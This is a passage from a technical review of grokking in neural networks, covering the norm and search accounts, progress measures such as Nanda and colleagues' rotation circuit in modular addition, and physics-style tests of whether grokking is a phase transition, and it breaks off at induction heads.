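With small batches, the delay nearly vanished because AdamW generalised about 40 times sooner than with full batches and memorised about three times later, measured in passes over the data. The target subspace still brought generalisation forward by factors of 74 and 22. A missing delay therefore means only that memorisation took nearly as long as generalisation, and the network may still have had something to search for.

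The delay also depends on the size of the task, in a way that starting alignment can't explain. For permutations of six objects, a random start has an alignment of only 25/720, or 0.035, compared with 0.133 for five objects. The power law fitted to five objects would predict a much longer delay, but the median grokking step was 1,303, so the power law can't be used to compare tasks. The larger table supplies more training examples, which probably outweighs the worse start.

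The evidence on model size is more limited. Transformers with two to twelve layers grokked at median steps between 500 and 5,000 when restricted to the target subspace, with no steady trend as depth increased. Without the restriction, two of five transformers with two layers failed to grok within their training budgets, as did six of seven with six layers and two of six with twelve. The researchers varied the learning rate along with the depth and stopped some runs early, so we can't tell from these figures whether larger models have longer delays.

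If slow optimisation causes the delay, a better optimiser should shorten it. Grokfast, an early attempt from 2024, amplifies the slowly changing part of the gradient. Jeong and colleagues tuned it and five other published methods on the permutation task, with three seeds each. The median grokking step was 59,250 with ordinary training and 77,500 with Grokfast. The fastest method, GrokAlign, took 4,250 steps, while networks trained with the Muon optimiser never grokked. Three seeds on one task are weak evidence of how these methods perform elsewhere. The target subspace took 150 steps, but it uses the structure of the answers, so the comparison isn't fair. It still shows how much of the delay remains with even the best general method.

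### Whether norm and search are compatible

Both research teams suggest that their accounts may be compatible. Truong and colleagues propose that the norm determines when a network generalises, while the formation of internal structure determines what it learns. Jeong and colleagues argue that weight decay changes how fast the search proceeds but not where it ends. The measurements of direction also connect the two accounts, because the norm experiments showed that the weights must change direction, and the permutation experiments show where the embeddings are heading.

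But the first-passage law can't be right for the permutation task. The settings were again η = 0.001 and λ = 1, and the delay was about 64,000 steps. With the κ of 0.21 measured for MLPs, V would have to shrink by a factor of about 400 billion to produce that delay. In the modular-arithmetic networks, it shrank by a factor of about four or five. The norm in the permutation networks must have settled long before they grokked, so something other than the shrinking norm must have caused most of their delay.

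The response to weight decay points the same way. A delay proportional to 1/λ should quadruple when λ falls to a quarter.

| Weight decay (λ) | Median grokking step |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 137,600 |
| 0.5 | 85,700 |
| 1 | 60,800 |
| 2 | 69,000 |

Reducing λ from 1 to 0.25 multiplied the median grokking step by only 2.3, whereas the 1/(ηλ) rule predicts a factor of 4. Raising λ from 1 to 2 didn't lower the median at all. Each median comes from three seeds, but the gap between 2.3 and 4 is large. On modular addition, where the search seems to be short, the rule works over a 41-fold range.

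The norm account could still hold in a looser form. Weight decay could set the speed of the search by setting the norm at which the weights settle, even if the delay isn't the time the norm takes to fall. If so, changing λ should multiply a network's grokking step by a similar factor whatever its starting alignment. The data are roughly consistent with this. On logarithmic scales, the slope of the grokking step against starting alignment stayed between −2.4 and −2.6 in all seven combinations of weight decay and noise, though the confidence intervals were wide.

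No experiment has yet combined the two interventions. Such an experiment would hold the norm at several fixed values on the permutation task and, at each value, start networks at several alignments. If the norm affects only the speed of the search, a higher norm should lengthen the search by the same factor at every starting alignment. If a high norm instead keeps the network from leaving its memorised solution, it should have much less effect on networks that start close enough to the target to generalise before they memorise.

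The search account applies to a limited range of tasks because constructing the target subspace requires inputs that combine according to a known symmetry, with each input given to the network as a separate symbol. For handwritten digits or ordinary text, nobody can yet specify the subspace before training, so researchers have to look for it in partly trained networks.

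## Looking inside the network for the change

According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have taken this kind of search furthest in grokking. Later work has followed the example of *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113. They then examined copies of the network saved during training to see how much of the method was in place in each one. A quantity like this, which changes inside the network before test accuracy does, is called a progress measure.

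They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible equations, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Each step used the whole training set.

### Addition by rotation

On a clock face with 113 hours, adding b to a means turning the hand b hours further on from a. The trained network does this on several clock faces at once. On each face the hand moves at a different frequency k, going round k times as a runs from 0 to 113. The calculation has three steps:

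1. The embedding turns a into the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113, and does the same for b.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values together. Identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y then give the cosine and sine for a + b.
3. The output layer gives every possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), and adds up the scores over all the frequencies in use.

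Each cosine is largest when c is correct, but a single frequency barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 instead of 1. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total over both frequencies is about 0.008, compared with 2 for the correct answer. This network used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Cosines at these frequencies account for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. This fit could be a coincidence, so removing parts of the calculation provides stronger evidence. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything except the key frequencies from the output, test loss fell by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions that carry those frequencies into the output layer, loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives every answer equal probability. Four networks trained from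 other random seeds used the same method, with three or four frequencies each.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Two measurements follow from this description, and a researcher can make both on any saved copy of the network.

- Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything except the key frequencies from the output. It falls once the rotation method starts to work, even if memorised answers still swamp it in the full network.
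- Excluded loss is the training loss after deleting only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over all frequencies, so excluded loss stays low while the network depends on them. It rises as the network comes to depend on rotation.

Nanda and colleagues divided the main run into three stages, after which the network was stable.

| Stage | Steps | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
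|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls with the training loss | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular calculation. The rotation circuit formed over about 8,000 steps, while training loss and test loss changed little. Test accuracy jumped only during the cleanup, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers.

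A rough calculation shows why accuracy jumps so late. Suppose that on an unseen equation the circuit raises the correct answer's score by g, while leftover memorisation adds random noise of typical size m to each of the 113 scores. The network is right only if the correct answer scores higher than all 112 wrong ones. This happens about 8% of the time when g equals m, 48% when g is 2.5m, and 99% when g is 5m. A steady rise in g and a steady fall in m can therefore produce a sharp rise in accuracy.

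The run therefore partly supports both sides. The circuit had been growing for thousands of steps before accuracy jumped, so the jump does not mark when the network learned the rule. But the network also came to answer the training equations by a different method, a qualitative change that mostly happened while the ordinary curves were flat.

### Progress behind a flat loss

*Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the term "progress measure" to research on parity. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether an odd number of certain bits in a random string were 1s, without telling them which bits mattered. Identifying only some of those bits doesn't help, because a prediction that misidentifies even one is no better than chance. The networks' error typically stays near 50% for most of training and then drops quickly.

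Three results suggest that the network does not find the right bits by random search. If it did, some runs would succeed almost at once, but in a million runs none did. Runs with the same starting weights finished at similar times even when they saw different data. Making the network much wider also did not speed up learning as much as running many random searches in parallel would.

Barak and colleagues show that the gradient contains a weak but consistent signal that pushes slightly harder on the weights for the relevant bits. The total push grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random noise grows only with the square root of that number. If the push is 0.05 per step and the noise is 1, then after 100 steps the push totals 5 and the noise about 10. After 10,000 steps, the push totals 500 and the noise about 100. The loss starts to fall only when the relevant weights have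 outgrown all the others. Barak and colleagues also prove that a simplified network spends nearly all of its training time with an error of at least 49%.

One study measured progress by the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This measure grew steadily while the loss was flat, and it looked clearly different when the network was trained on noise. The comparison matters because weights move during any training run.

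Most of these experiments used fresh examples at every step, so the networks had nothing to memorise and grokked only when trained on a small fixed set instead. The plateau also depends on the network. In very wide networks with a polynomial activation function and large batches, the error fell steadily from the beginning, so the same kind of progress was visible in the ordinary error curve.

### A late jump without gradient descent

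In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues produced a similar plateau in a method whose training loss is zero throughout. The method repeatedly fits a kernel machine exactly to the training equations, measures which combinations of inputs most affect the machine's output, and rescales the inputs to emphasise those combinations.

On arithmetic modulo 61, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss stayed flat for about the first eight rounds, then both improved sharply. The loss on the correct answer's score alone followed the same path, so neither an accuracy threshold nor averaging over the 61 possible answers can explain the jump.

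The learned features changed from the start. For addition, they form a table that gradually takes on a striped pattern, with the same value along each diagonal. Mallinar and colleagues measured how far the table was from perfect stripes and how similar it was to the table at the end of training. Both measures improved almost linearly while the test loss was flat.

The stripes also help when the researchers supply them. Neural networks trained on 17.5% of the table reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs when their inputs first passed through a random striped matrix. Networks with ordinary inputs had not reached 100% after 3,000 epochs.

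Mallinar and colleagues conclude that a switch from lazy to rich training can't be a general explanation of grokking. Their method shows that a late jump can happen without such a switch. But the method updates its features in every round by design, so it provides little evidence about whether an ordinary network makes the switch. In their neural networks, the stripes began to form early for multiplication and division but late for addition and subtraction.

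### A slow representation and a fast readout

*Two Speeds of Learning* looks for the switch in ordinary networks. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues divide each network into the readout, which is its last layer, and the earlier layers, which produce the representation. They project the representation onto randomly chosen directions and check whether flat boundaries can still separate the classes. The number of directions at which this works half the time is called the critical dimension, and a lower value means the network has separated the classes more clearly.

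The critical dimension fell throughout training, whereas it would have stayed level until grokking began if the features had been fixed until then. Across modular addition, permutations and parity, roughly 20–80% of the total decrease for training examples came before test accuracy started to rise, as did 5–50% of the decrease for test examples. The representation was therefore improving during the delay, which is evidence against a strict switch. But at least half of the improvement for test examples came after the delay, so the figures don't show a steady rate of learning either.

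The readout's bias towards the training examples was typically largest between memorisation and grokking. It was much smaller in comparison runs that did not grok.

The same measurements cast doubt on the grokking that Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced with handwritten digits. The accuracy curves resemble those for modular addition, but Chou and colleagues found that the representation got worse during the delay instead of better. The critical dimension rose, and a new readout fitted to the representation became less accurate. Final test accuracy was only about 80%. With normal starting weights and all the training images, both the delay and the deterioration disappeared.

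### Symmetry and groups of components

Other measures start from the task instead of the trained network. In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) use rules that every correct solution must obey. For example, addition gives the same answer for 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, so they measure how much the network's predicted probabilities differ between such pairs. They also tested networks that learned distances in a graph or comparisons such as who is older. In 20 runs per task, a rough threshold in how much the network violated these rules separated checkpoints with perfect test accuracy from the rest.

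This is partly true by definition, because a network that gives the correct answer to every equation with high confidence also gives matching answers to 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. Low symmetry violation is therefore expected at a solved checkpoint. A fall well before test accuracy rises would be more informative. Hwang and Park report that encouraging the symmetry during training speeds up grokking, which is better evidence that the symmetry matters.

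A component can also be hard to interpret by itself. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, when one of the four attention heads attended more to the first number, another attended less by almost the same amount. Together the two heads strengthened the key frequencies, which neither head's attention pattern would suggest alone. *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization* goes further and treats coordination between circuits as a cause of grokking.

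*Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024) measures the information that groups of neurons carry together. A pair of neurons can carry information that neither carries alone, just as you need to see both of two random bits to know whether they match. Such a measure can detect a change that no single neuron shows, but detecting one is not enough to establish a phase transition in the physical sense.

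### Picking the winners afterwards

Barez and colleagues point out that researchers typically derive a progress measure from the finished network and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Mallinar and colleagues say the same of their own measures, which they call "a posteriori". For multiplication, the stripes in the features appear only after the numbers are reordered by a rule from group theory, so someone who did not know the rule could have seen no pattern in them.

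Working backwards can also create the appearance of gradual progress. If 56 quantities move up or down at random at every step, and we choose the five that end highest, their past values will on average rise in a straight line from the start of the run to the end, even though nothing was driving them upwards. Measuring similarity to the final features has a related weakness, because the similarity must reach 100% by the end of any run, including one that never generalises.

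Nanda and colleagues' result holds up fairly well against this objection. Restricted and excluded loss measure how the network performs without certain parts, so random drift in an internal quantity would not be enough to change them. The researchers also computed excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and took the highest, which doesn't require knowing in advance which frequencies the network will end up using, and got broadly similar curves. In a run without weight decay, which never grokked, excluded loss did not rise.

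### Where one stage ends

The evidence for the number of stages is weaker than the evidence that the circuit exists. Nanda and colleagues placed the boundaries between stages near bends in smooth curves. Memorisation ended at around step 1,400 in all five of their runs, but the later boundaries varied between seeds. Chou and colleagues used the accuracy curves to divide training into four periods, so these can't be independent evidence that the network changes when accuracy does.

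Hwang and Park also describe three stages, but in theirs the network memorises, then acquires the symmetry and generalises, and only then arranges the numbers in an orderly shape such as a circle. Nanda and colleagues put generalisation in the last stage, after the circular structure has formed. The two accounts list different stages for the same task because the researchers measured different things, but they are probably compatible. A circle is hard to see in a plot while other components of the embedding are still large, and both teams found that the embedding becomes simpler late in training.

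A statistical model can locate the boundaries between stages, which avoids judging them by eye. The course notes *Grokking* (Sri Harsha and Nikhil, 2024) describe how Hu and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model to summaries of the weights, such as their norm, recorded during training. The model assumes that training moves between a few unobserved states and estimates when each move happened. On modular addition and parity, it separated memorisation from generalisation and showed that some seeds passed through extra states that lengthened training. But because it assumes separate states, it would also divide a smooth drift into pieces. Its states are evidence of stages only if it predicts new runs better than a model with continuous change.

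Gradual change inside a network doesn't settle whether it learns in stages either. The steady growth of the rotation circuit can be cited as evidence of one smooth process or of a hidden stage, because the first claim is about the speed of change and the second is about the network's method. Evidence for a change of method has to show that the network's answers depend on something they did not depend on before, as excluded loss does.

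### What would make a measure convincing

Researchers should choose the measure and the value that counts as a change before they look at the runs they want to explain. Jeong and colleagues' target subspace meets the first of these conditions because they computed it from the table of answers. The measures in this section have different requirements.

| Measure | What a researcher must know to compute it | What the researchers compared it with |
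|---|---|---|
| Excluded loss, highest of 56 frequencies | That the method uses frequencies | For excluded loss generally, a run without weight decay |
| Largest weight change | The starting weights | Training on noise |
| Similarity to final features | The finished model | Test loss and accuracy in the same run |
| Symmetry violation | The symmetries of the task | Checkpoints that had not generalised |
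| Critical dimension | The correct labels | A strict switch from lazy to rich training |

The measure should then work on new seeds and new tasks, including runs that never generalise, because many quantities change during training whatever the outcome. Sri Harsha and Nikhil recount that Murty and colleagues tested three internal measures on transformers learning the nested structure of sentences. One of them, how closely the network's calculations resembled a tree, reliably predicted which models would generalise. The other two did not, although the weight norm grew during training and attention became more selective in deeper models.

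Showing that a particular structure inside a network causes faster grokking requires an intervention and a control of equal strength. The intervention gives the network a structure that fits the task, and the control gives it one that is just as orderly but doesn't fit. If the fit matters, only the first should speed up grokking. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) calls this a "coherent-but-wrong" control. Without it, the benefit could come from orderly structure of any kind.

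Predicting when grokking will happen is a harder test, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't do this. Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as anything that helps predict the remaining training time, but they warn that some such measures are trivial. For some training procedures, even the step number qualifies. A useful measure therefore has to predict better than a simple guess based on earlier runs. If those runs all grokked between steps 9,000 and 11,000, a guess of 10,000 for the next run will probably be within about 10%.

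## Testing whether grokking is a phase transition

Progress measures can show that a network changed its method, but they can't establish a phase transition because they track a single network over time. Physicists have standard tests for phase transitions, and researchers have applied most of them to grokking. The results conflict, partly because each group tested a different kind of network.

### What physicists require

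The tests track how an order parameter, such as density, changes with a control parameter, such as temperature. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) describes the two main types of transition. In a first-order transition, such as the melting of ice, the order parameter jumps. In a continuous (second-order) transition, such as a magnet losing its magnetisation as it heats up, the order parameter changes without a jump. Near the critical point, it varies as a power of the distance from that point, and physicists call that power a critical exponent. According to *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026), these exponents depend only on the system's dimension, its symmetry and the range of its interactions, so very different materials can share them.

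Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, explain why both types of phase transition are perfectly sharp only at infinite size. In a system of size d, the probability of an order parameter Φ is roughly proportional to exp(−d·S(Φ)), where S is a smooth function that does not grow with d. Suppose S has two equally wide low points, one of them lower by 0.01. At d = 100, the system spends about 73% of its time in the lower one, and at d = 10,000 practically all of it. When a change in the control parameter reverses which point is lower, the system therefore moves from one to the other gradually if it is small and abruptly if it is large.

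The two low points also explain three signs of a first-order transition. Both states can coexist near the transition, a barrier of unlikely states separates them, and a system can stay in its old state after the other has become more favourable. Because of this last effect, called hysteresis, the system's state depends on its history.

However, hysteresis is not a decisive test. *Thermodynamic evidence for interaction-driven first-order topological quantum phase transitions* (2026) reports an electronic material in which hysteresis was undetectable at the lowest temperature and appeared only on warming. Conversely, Ritort's *Glassiness in a model without energy barriers* describes a model that has no phase transition but still shows hysteresis because it relaxes extremely slowly.

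### A boundary in a parameter and an event in time

Very pure water can stay liquid at −5°C for a long time and then freeze within seconds. This freezing is an event in time, whereas the phase transition is the boundary at 0°C between the temperatures where ice is stable and those where liquid water is.

A grokking curve shows a change over time, like a record of water freezing. To find a phase boundary, a researcher has to vary a condition such as dataset size, train each network until it settles, and compare the final states. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues varied conditions in this way to map four outcomes, but they trained for at most 100,000 steps, so some of the boundaries on their map may separate fast runs from slow ones. Even a real boundary doesn't have to involve a new kind of learning. The linear student has a boundary at r = 1, where its grokking delay grows without limit, although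 its features never change.

### Solvable models with critical exponents

Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, use training time itself as the control parameter and test error as the order parameter. Their simplest model classifies points on a line. Positive examples lie to the right of ε and negative ones to the left of −ε, with a gap between them. The classifier has one adjustable number, the position b of its boundary. Without regularisation, b moves as

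b(t) = x̄ + (b(0) − x̄)·exp(−t)

where x̄ is the average training input. While b is to the right of the gap, the test error is ½(1 − exp(ε − b)). Once b is inside the gap, the error is zero.

Suppose ε = 0.1, x̄ = 0, b starts at 1, and the nearest positive training example is at 0.5. The training error reaches zero at t = 0.69, when the classifier still gets 16% of test examples wrong. The test error reaches zero at t = 2.30. It falls linearly just before then, so the critical exponent is 1.

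The corner in this curve is exact because the model averages over infinitely many test examples, which Žunkovič and Ilievski treat as the counterpart of an infinitely large system. But the test examples don't interact with one another or affect training, and b follows a single exponential throughout training. Test error can therefore have a mathematically sharp transition without any change in how the classifier learns.

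In a second model, the two classes fill balls in D dimensions, and Žunkovič and Ilievski derive an exponent of (D + 1)/2. They also calculate that, with plentiful data and weak regularisation, runs fall into two groups depending on their starting weights. Some generalise during a fast early movement, after short delays of varying length, and the rest all generalise after the same longer delay. Two clusters of grokking times can therefore come from one smooth process with a fast and a slow mode.

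Some training sets never lead to perfect generalisation. With two examples per class on the line and no regularisation, the probability of generalising perfectly is 1 − (1 + 2ε)·exp(−4ε), or 20% at ε = 0.1 and 73% at ε = 0.5.

For a more realistic test, they used rule 30, a cellular automaton in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained a linear classifier on fixed features of the row of cells. When the features identified the neighbours exactly, the average test error dropped to zero in a single jump of ¼, which they classify as first-order. The jump is ¼ because two neighbours have four possible combinations, so it can occur without a barrier or coexisting states. With three randomly chosen sets of features, the error fell continuously. The fitted exponents ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 depending on the features, so they are not universal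 in the way physical exponents are.

### A first-order theory of two-layer networks

Rubin and colleagues come closer to the textbook definition because they study the state that training settles into. They add random noise to gradient descent and train until the statistics of the weights stop changing. The control parameter can be the noise strength (σ²), the amount of data or the width of the network. The order parameter is the overlap between one hidden neuron's incoming weights and the direction that determines the correct answer.

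In the main example, the target is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a smaller cubic term. When the noise is strong, every neuron's overlap stays near zero. As the noise falls to a critical level, overlaps near 1 and −1 become as favourable as zero. The network then enters a mixed state in which only some neurons have aligned with the target, like droplets of water in vapour. Lowering the noise further, or adding data, eventually leaves only aligned neurons. Each neuron's overlap jumps, but the network's output can change gradually as the share of aligned neurons grows.

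The researchers trained ensembles of 200 networks at several scales, starting with 700 hidden neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. As they scaled the system up, the transition from not learning the cubic term to learning it became sharper around σ² = 0.18. They estimate that a network with fixed features would need about 500,000 examples to learn that term. This is good evidence that a boundary separates two kinds of learning and sharpens as the system grows.

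Solving the theory's equations numerically for modular addition at modulus 401 gives a mixed state that extends from σ² ≈ 0.227 down to about 0.175. The size of the error falls by 30% over that range.

The link to the grokking delay is weaker. The calculation replaces the finite training set with an average over all possible inputs, and Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that this "washes out" the difference between training and test performance. Their theory therefore has no state in which the network has memorised the training data but fails on other inputs. It explains when new features become favourable, but not how long a network takes to find them.

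### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that a critical dataset size separates memorising from generalising. They call a circuit more efficient if it produces larger logits for the same weight norm. When two circuits both fit the training data, weight decay strengthens the more efficient one and weakens the other. A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the dataset grows because it has to store each new example, while a circuit that computes the rule stays equally efficient because it already gives the right answer to new examples. The two are equally efficient at the critical size, so the network should end up using the rule above that size and memorised answers below it.

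Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed a larger norm to produce the same logit. Networks that relied almost entirely on the rotation method needed the same norm at every dataset size.

The theory also predicts "ungrokking". Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned the full table and continued training them on a small part of it. The networks already answered all of those equations correctly, yet when the part was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero. The drop was steep and came at the same dataset size regardless of the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. Most of the nine other tasks they tried gave the same result. This is strong evidence that dataset size affects which solution is stable, because these networks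 started with the rule and lost it.

Near the critical size, the two circuits might also balance each other, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 equations, and at least six ended with clearly partial test accuracy. In another run, on 1,532 equations (12% of the table), test accuracy reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more, and then rose to 100%. The researchers expect that many of the partial cases would also generalise fully with more training, so these may be slow runs rather than stable mixtures.

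Later researchers dispute Varma and colleagues' use of the weight norm to measure efficiency, because Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues found that the norm can rise as a network groks. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, suggest replacing the norm with entropy, which measures how many settings of the weights give a particular kind of solution. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, because some networks grok without weight decay, and speculate that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to weight decay.

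### Whether the boundary sharpens with size

Varma and colleagues used only one modulus for addition, so their results can't show whether the fall in accuracy gets steeper in larger systems. Bi and colleagues tested this by treating the modulus p as the system size and the training fraction as the control parameter. They used the same small two-layer transformer throughout. They ran a broad sweep over 13 prime moduli from 53 to 251 and a finer one over six moduli up to 397, with 50 seeds for every combination of modulus and fraction.

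Their order parameter, m, describes the network's internal signals on held-out equations. It is the logarithm of the variance in the five strongest directions divided by the variance in all the others, so it is large when a few patterns dominate. From it they computed a version of a standard quantity called the Binder cumulant:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

The brackets denote averages over seeds. At a phase transition, the curves of U for different system sizes should cross at the same value of the control parameter.

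The rise in m became steeper as the modulus grew. The curves of U crossed near a training fraction of 39% in the broad sweep and 42% in the finer one, where the crossings were closer together. Variation between seeds peaked near the boundary, and the peak grew with the modulus. A power law fit this growth better than a curve that levels off, by 11.4 AIC points in the broad sweep and 16.8 in the finer one. The broad sweep gave similar results for subtraction and multiplication, with somewhat higher critical fractions.

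These results are evidence against a change that stays gradual at every size, but the range of sizes is narrow. The largest modulus in the finer sweep is less than three times the smallest. The levelling curve also bends downward from the start, so it can't represent a peak whose growth speeds up before levelling off.

A more serious problem is that the runs stopped at 40,000 steps. The one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues grokked addition modulo 113 with 30% of the table in about 14,000 steps, and the run by Varma and colleagues eventually did so with 12%. The networks differ, but the comparison suggests that a boundary near 40% may separate runs that generalise within that limit from runs that need longer. The limit also gave larger systems far fewer passes over the data in which to settle. With batches of 512 and a training fraction of 40%, it allows over 13,000 epochs at modulus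 53 but only about 320 at modulus 397. Repeating some conditions with ten times as many steps would show whether the boundary moves.

Bi and colleagues could not determine the type of transition. At the two largest moduli, the lowest values of U were negative, which suggests a first-order transition. But the distribution of m across seeds had a single peak, and the coexisting states of a first-order transition should produce two.

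In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) instead varied the size of the model across eight scales. An effective dimension computed from the gradients rose from below 1 to above 1 when generalisation began. The test applies size scaling to an event during training, so it doesn't locate a boundary between final states. Bi and colleagues also argue against scaling the model in such tests, because each size is a different learning system.

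### Looking for a barrier

Zhang and colleagues searched for the barrier that a first-order transition requires. They treated the training loss as the energy of a physical system and estimated the entropy (the logarithm of the volume of weight settings) for each combination of training loss and test accuracy. Their sampling method pushes the weights away from combinations it has already visited until it has covered them all evenly. They applied it to a one-layer transformer trained on half the table for arithmetic modulo 67. Addition alone took 60 million updates, or roughly 6,000 GPU-hours.

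If there were an entropy barrier, few solutions would have both low training loss and intermediate test accuracy, so the network would have few routes from memorising to generalising. Zhang and colleagues found no such scarcity for x + y or x² + y, the two tasks on which the network grokked. The most common kind of solution at low training loss generalised well, and its test accuracy changed continuously with the loss.

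They therefore compare grokking to the relaxation of glass. A liquid that cools too quickly to crystallise becomes a disordered glass, which rearranges very slowly. They argue that training similarly reduces the loss so fast that the network gets stuck among uncommon, memorising solutions, which it leaves slowly because the gradients there are tiny. When they held the weight norm at 30, training stayed close to the most common solutions and the delay largely disappeared. With WanD, an experimental optimiser that explores more widely, the network generalised after about 2,000 steps with almost no delay, while the norm rose to about 175.

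For this network, the result is good evidence against an entropy barrier. It doesn't settle the wider question, for several reasons:

- Zhang and colleagues argue that a continuous accuracy curve rules out a first-order transition, but every curve is continuous in a finite system, and they tested only one modulus.
- They kept the training fraction at 50%, so they did not test for a boundary in dataset size.
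- Their energy excludes the penalty from weight decay, which creates the boundary in the theory of Varma and colleagues.
- Their network and data differ from those of Rubin and colleagues, as they point out themselves.

*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) adds that the entropy calculation doesn't describe the motion of the weights directly.

*An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) mentions another study, which found that barriers in test loss between a disturbed and an undisturbed copy of a network shrank towards zero. Barriers in test loss can't trap a network, because training uses only the training loss.

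### Dependence on history

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate both a barrier and hysteresis in a three-layer linear network. The control parameter is β, the strength of a penalty on large weights. For a mode with target strength s and learned strength a, the loss is

½(a − s)² + ½β·a^(2/3)

The penalty rises so steeply near a = 0 that learning a little of the mode increases the loss. With s = 0.8 and β = 0.8, the loss is 0.320 at a = 0, rises to 0.336 at a = 0.05, and falls to 0.296 at a = 0.45. Gradient descent without noise would never leave zero, even though the loss is lower at a = 0.45.

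Ersoy and Wiesner trained a network with two modes. From random weights, it learned both in about 10 epochs. When they removed one mode with a strong penalty and then weakened the penalty, the network took about 5,500 epochs to recover that mode. It recovered when noise from small batches carried it over a barrier in the loss landscape. The waiting time grew exponentially as the learning rate fell (R² = 0.991), as theory predicts for this kind of escape.

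This is a clear first-order transition, but its connection to ordinary grokking is doubtful. The long delay occurred only in networks the researchers had deliberately trapped, whereas ordinary networks grok from random weights. The linear network also can't memorise its noisy data. In the run most like grokking, training and test error fell together at the end, so the network had not fitted its training data first. Noise is also unlikely to be a general cause of grokking, since networks grok with full batches, and stronger gradient noise barely shortened the delay in Jeong and colleagues' experiments.

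Varma and colleagues found that the final accuracy of a network that does grok can depend on the weights it starts from. One run from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 equations. Networks that had already grokked ended at the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. The grokked networks also reached a lower training loss than networks trained from random weights on the same amount of data, so the random starts had led to worse solutions. Varma and colleagues conclude that the idea of a single critical dataset size is "oversimplified".

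A barrier could explain this gap, but so could slow relaxation of the kind in Ritort's model. Experiments that approach the boundary from both sides, with increasing training times and several moduli, could distinguish the two. If the gap steadily closes in longer runs, slow relaxation is the more likely cause. If it stays open while the change on each side gets steeper with the modulus, the case for a first-order transition is much stronger.

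| Criterion | Shown | Contradicted | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A control parameter that changes the final state | Rubin and colleagues: noise, in two-layer networks. Varma and colleagues: dataset size, in one-layer transformers that had already grokked | None | Dataset size, in transformers trained from random weights until they settle |
| An order parameter inside the network | Rubin and colleagues: overlap with the target. Bi and colleagues: concentration of signals in a two-layer transformer | None | Whether the same quantity works across architectures |
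| Sharpening with size | Rubin and colleagues: two-layer networks. Bi and colleagues: a two-layer transformer, within 40,000 steps | None | Ungrokking at several moduli |
| Critical exponents | Žunkovič and Ilievski: linear classifiers with fixed features | None | Reliable values for transformers |
| Coexisting states | Rubin and colleagues: neurons within one network. Ersoy and Wiesner: deep linear networks | Bi and colleagues: a single peak across seeds | Larger moduli and longer runs |
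| A barrier | Ersoy and Wiesner: deep linear networks | Zhang and colleagues: a one-layer transformer, modulo 67 | The same transformer with the weight-decay penalty included |
| Dependence on history | Varma and colleagues: one-layer transformers. Ersoy and Wiesner: deep linear networks | None | Whether the gap in transformers survives longer training |

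## Stages in the training of language models

The networks in most of these experiments learn one rule from a few thousand equations, which they see repeatedly. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from an enormous body of text, and usually sees each passage about once. It has little opportunity to fit its training text long before it can predict new text, so training and test loss tend to fall together. Any stages in its training have to show up in other ways, such as a bend in the loss curve, a sudden new ability or a change inside the network.

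### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 34 transformers during training, provides the best-known example. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If "Mrs Dursley" appears early in a text, the head makes "Dursley" more likely when "Mrs" appears again. It depends on a head in an earlier layer, which labels each token with the one before it. The induction head uses these labels to find the token that followed "Mrs" last time, and copies it.

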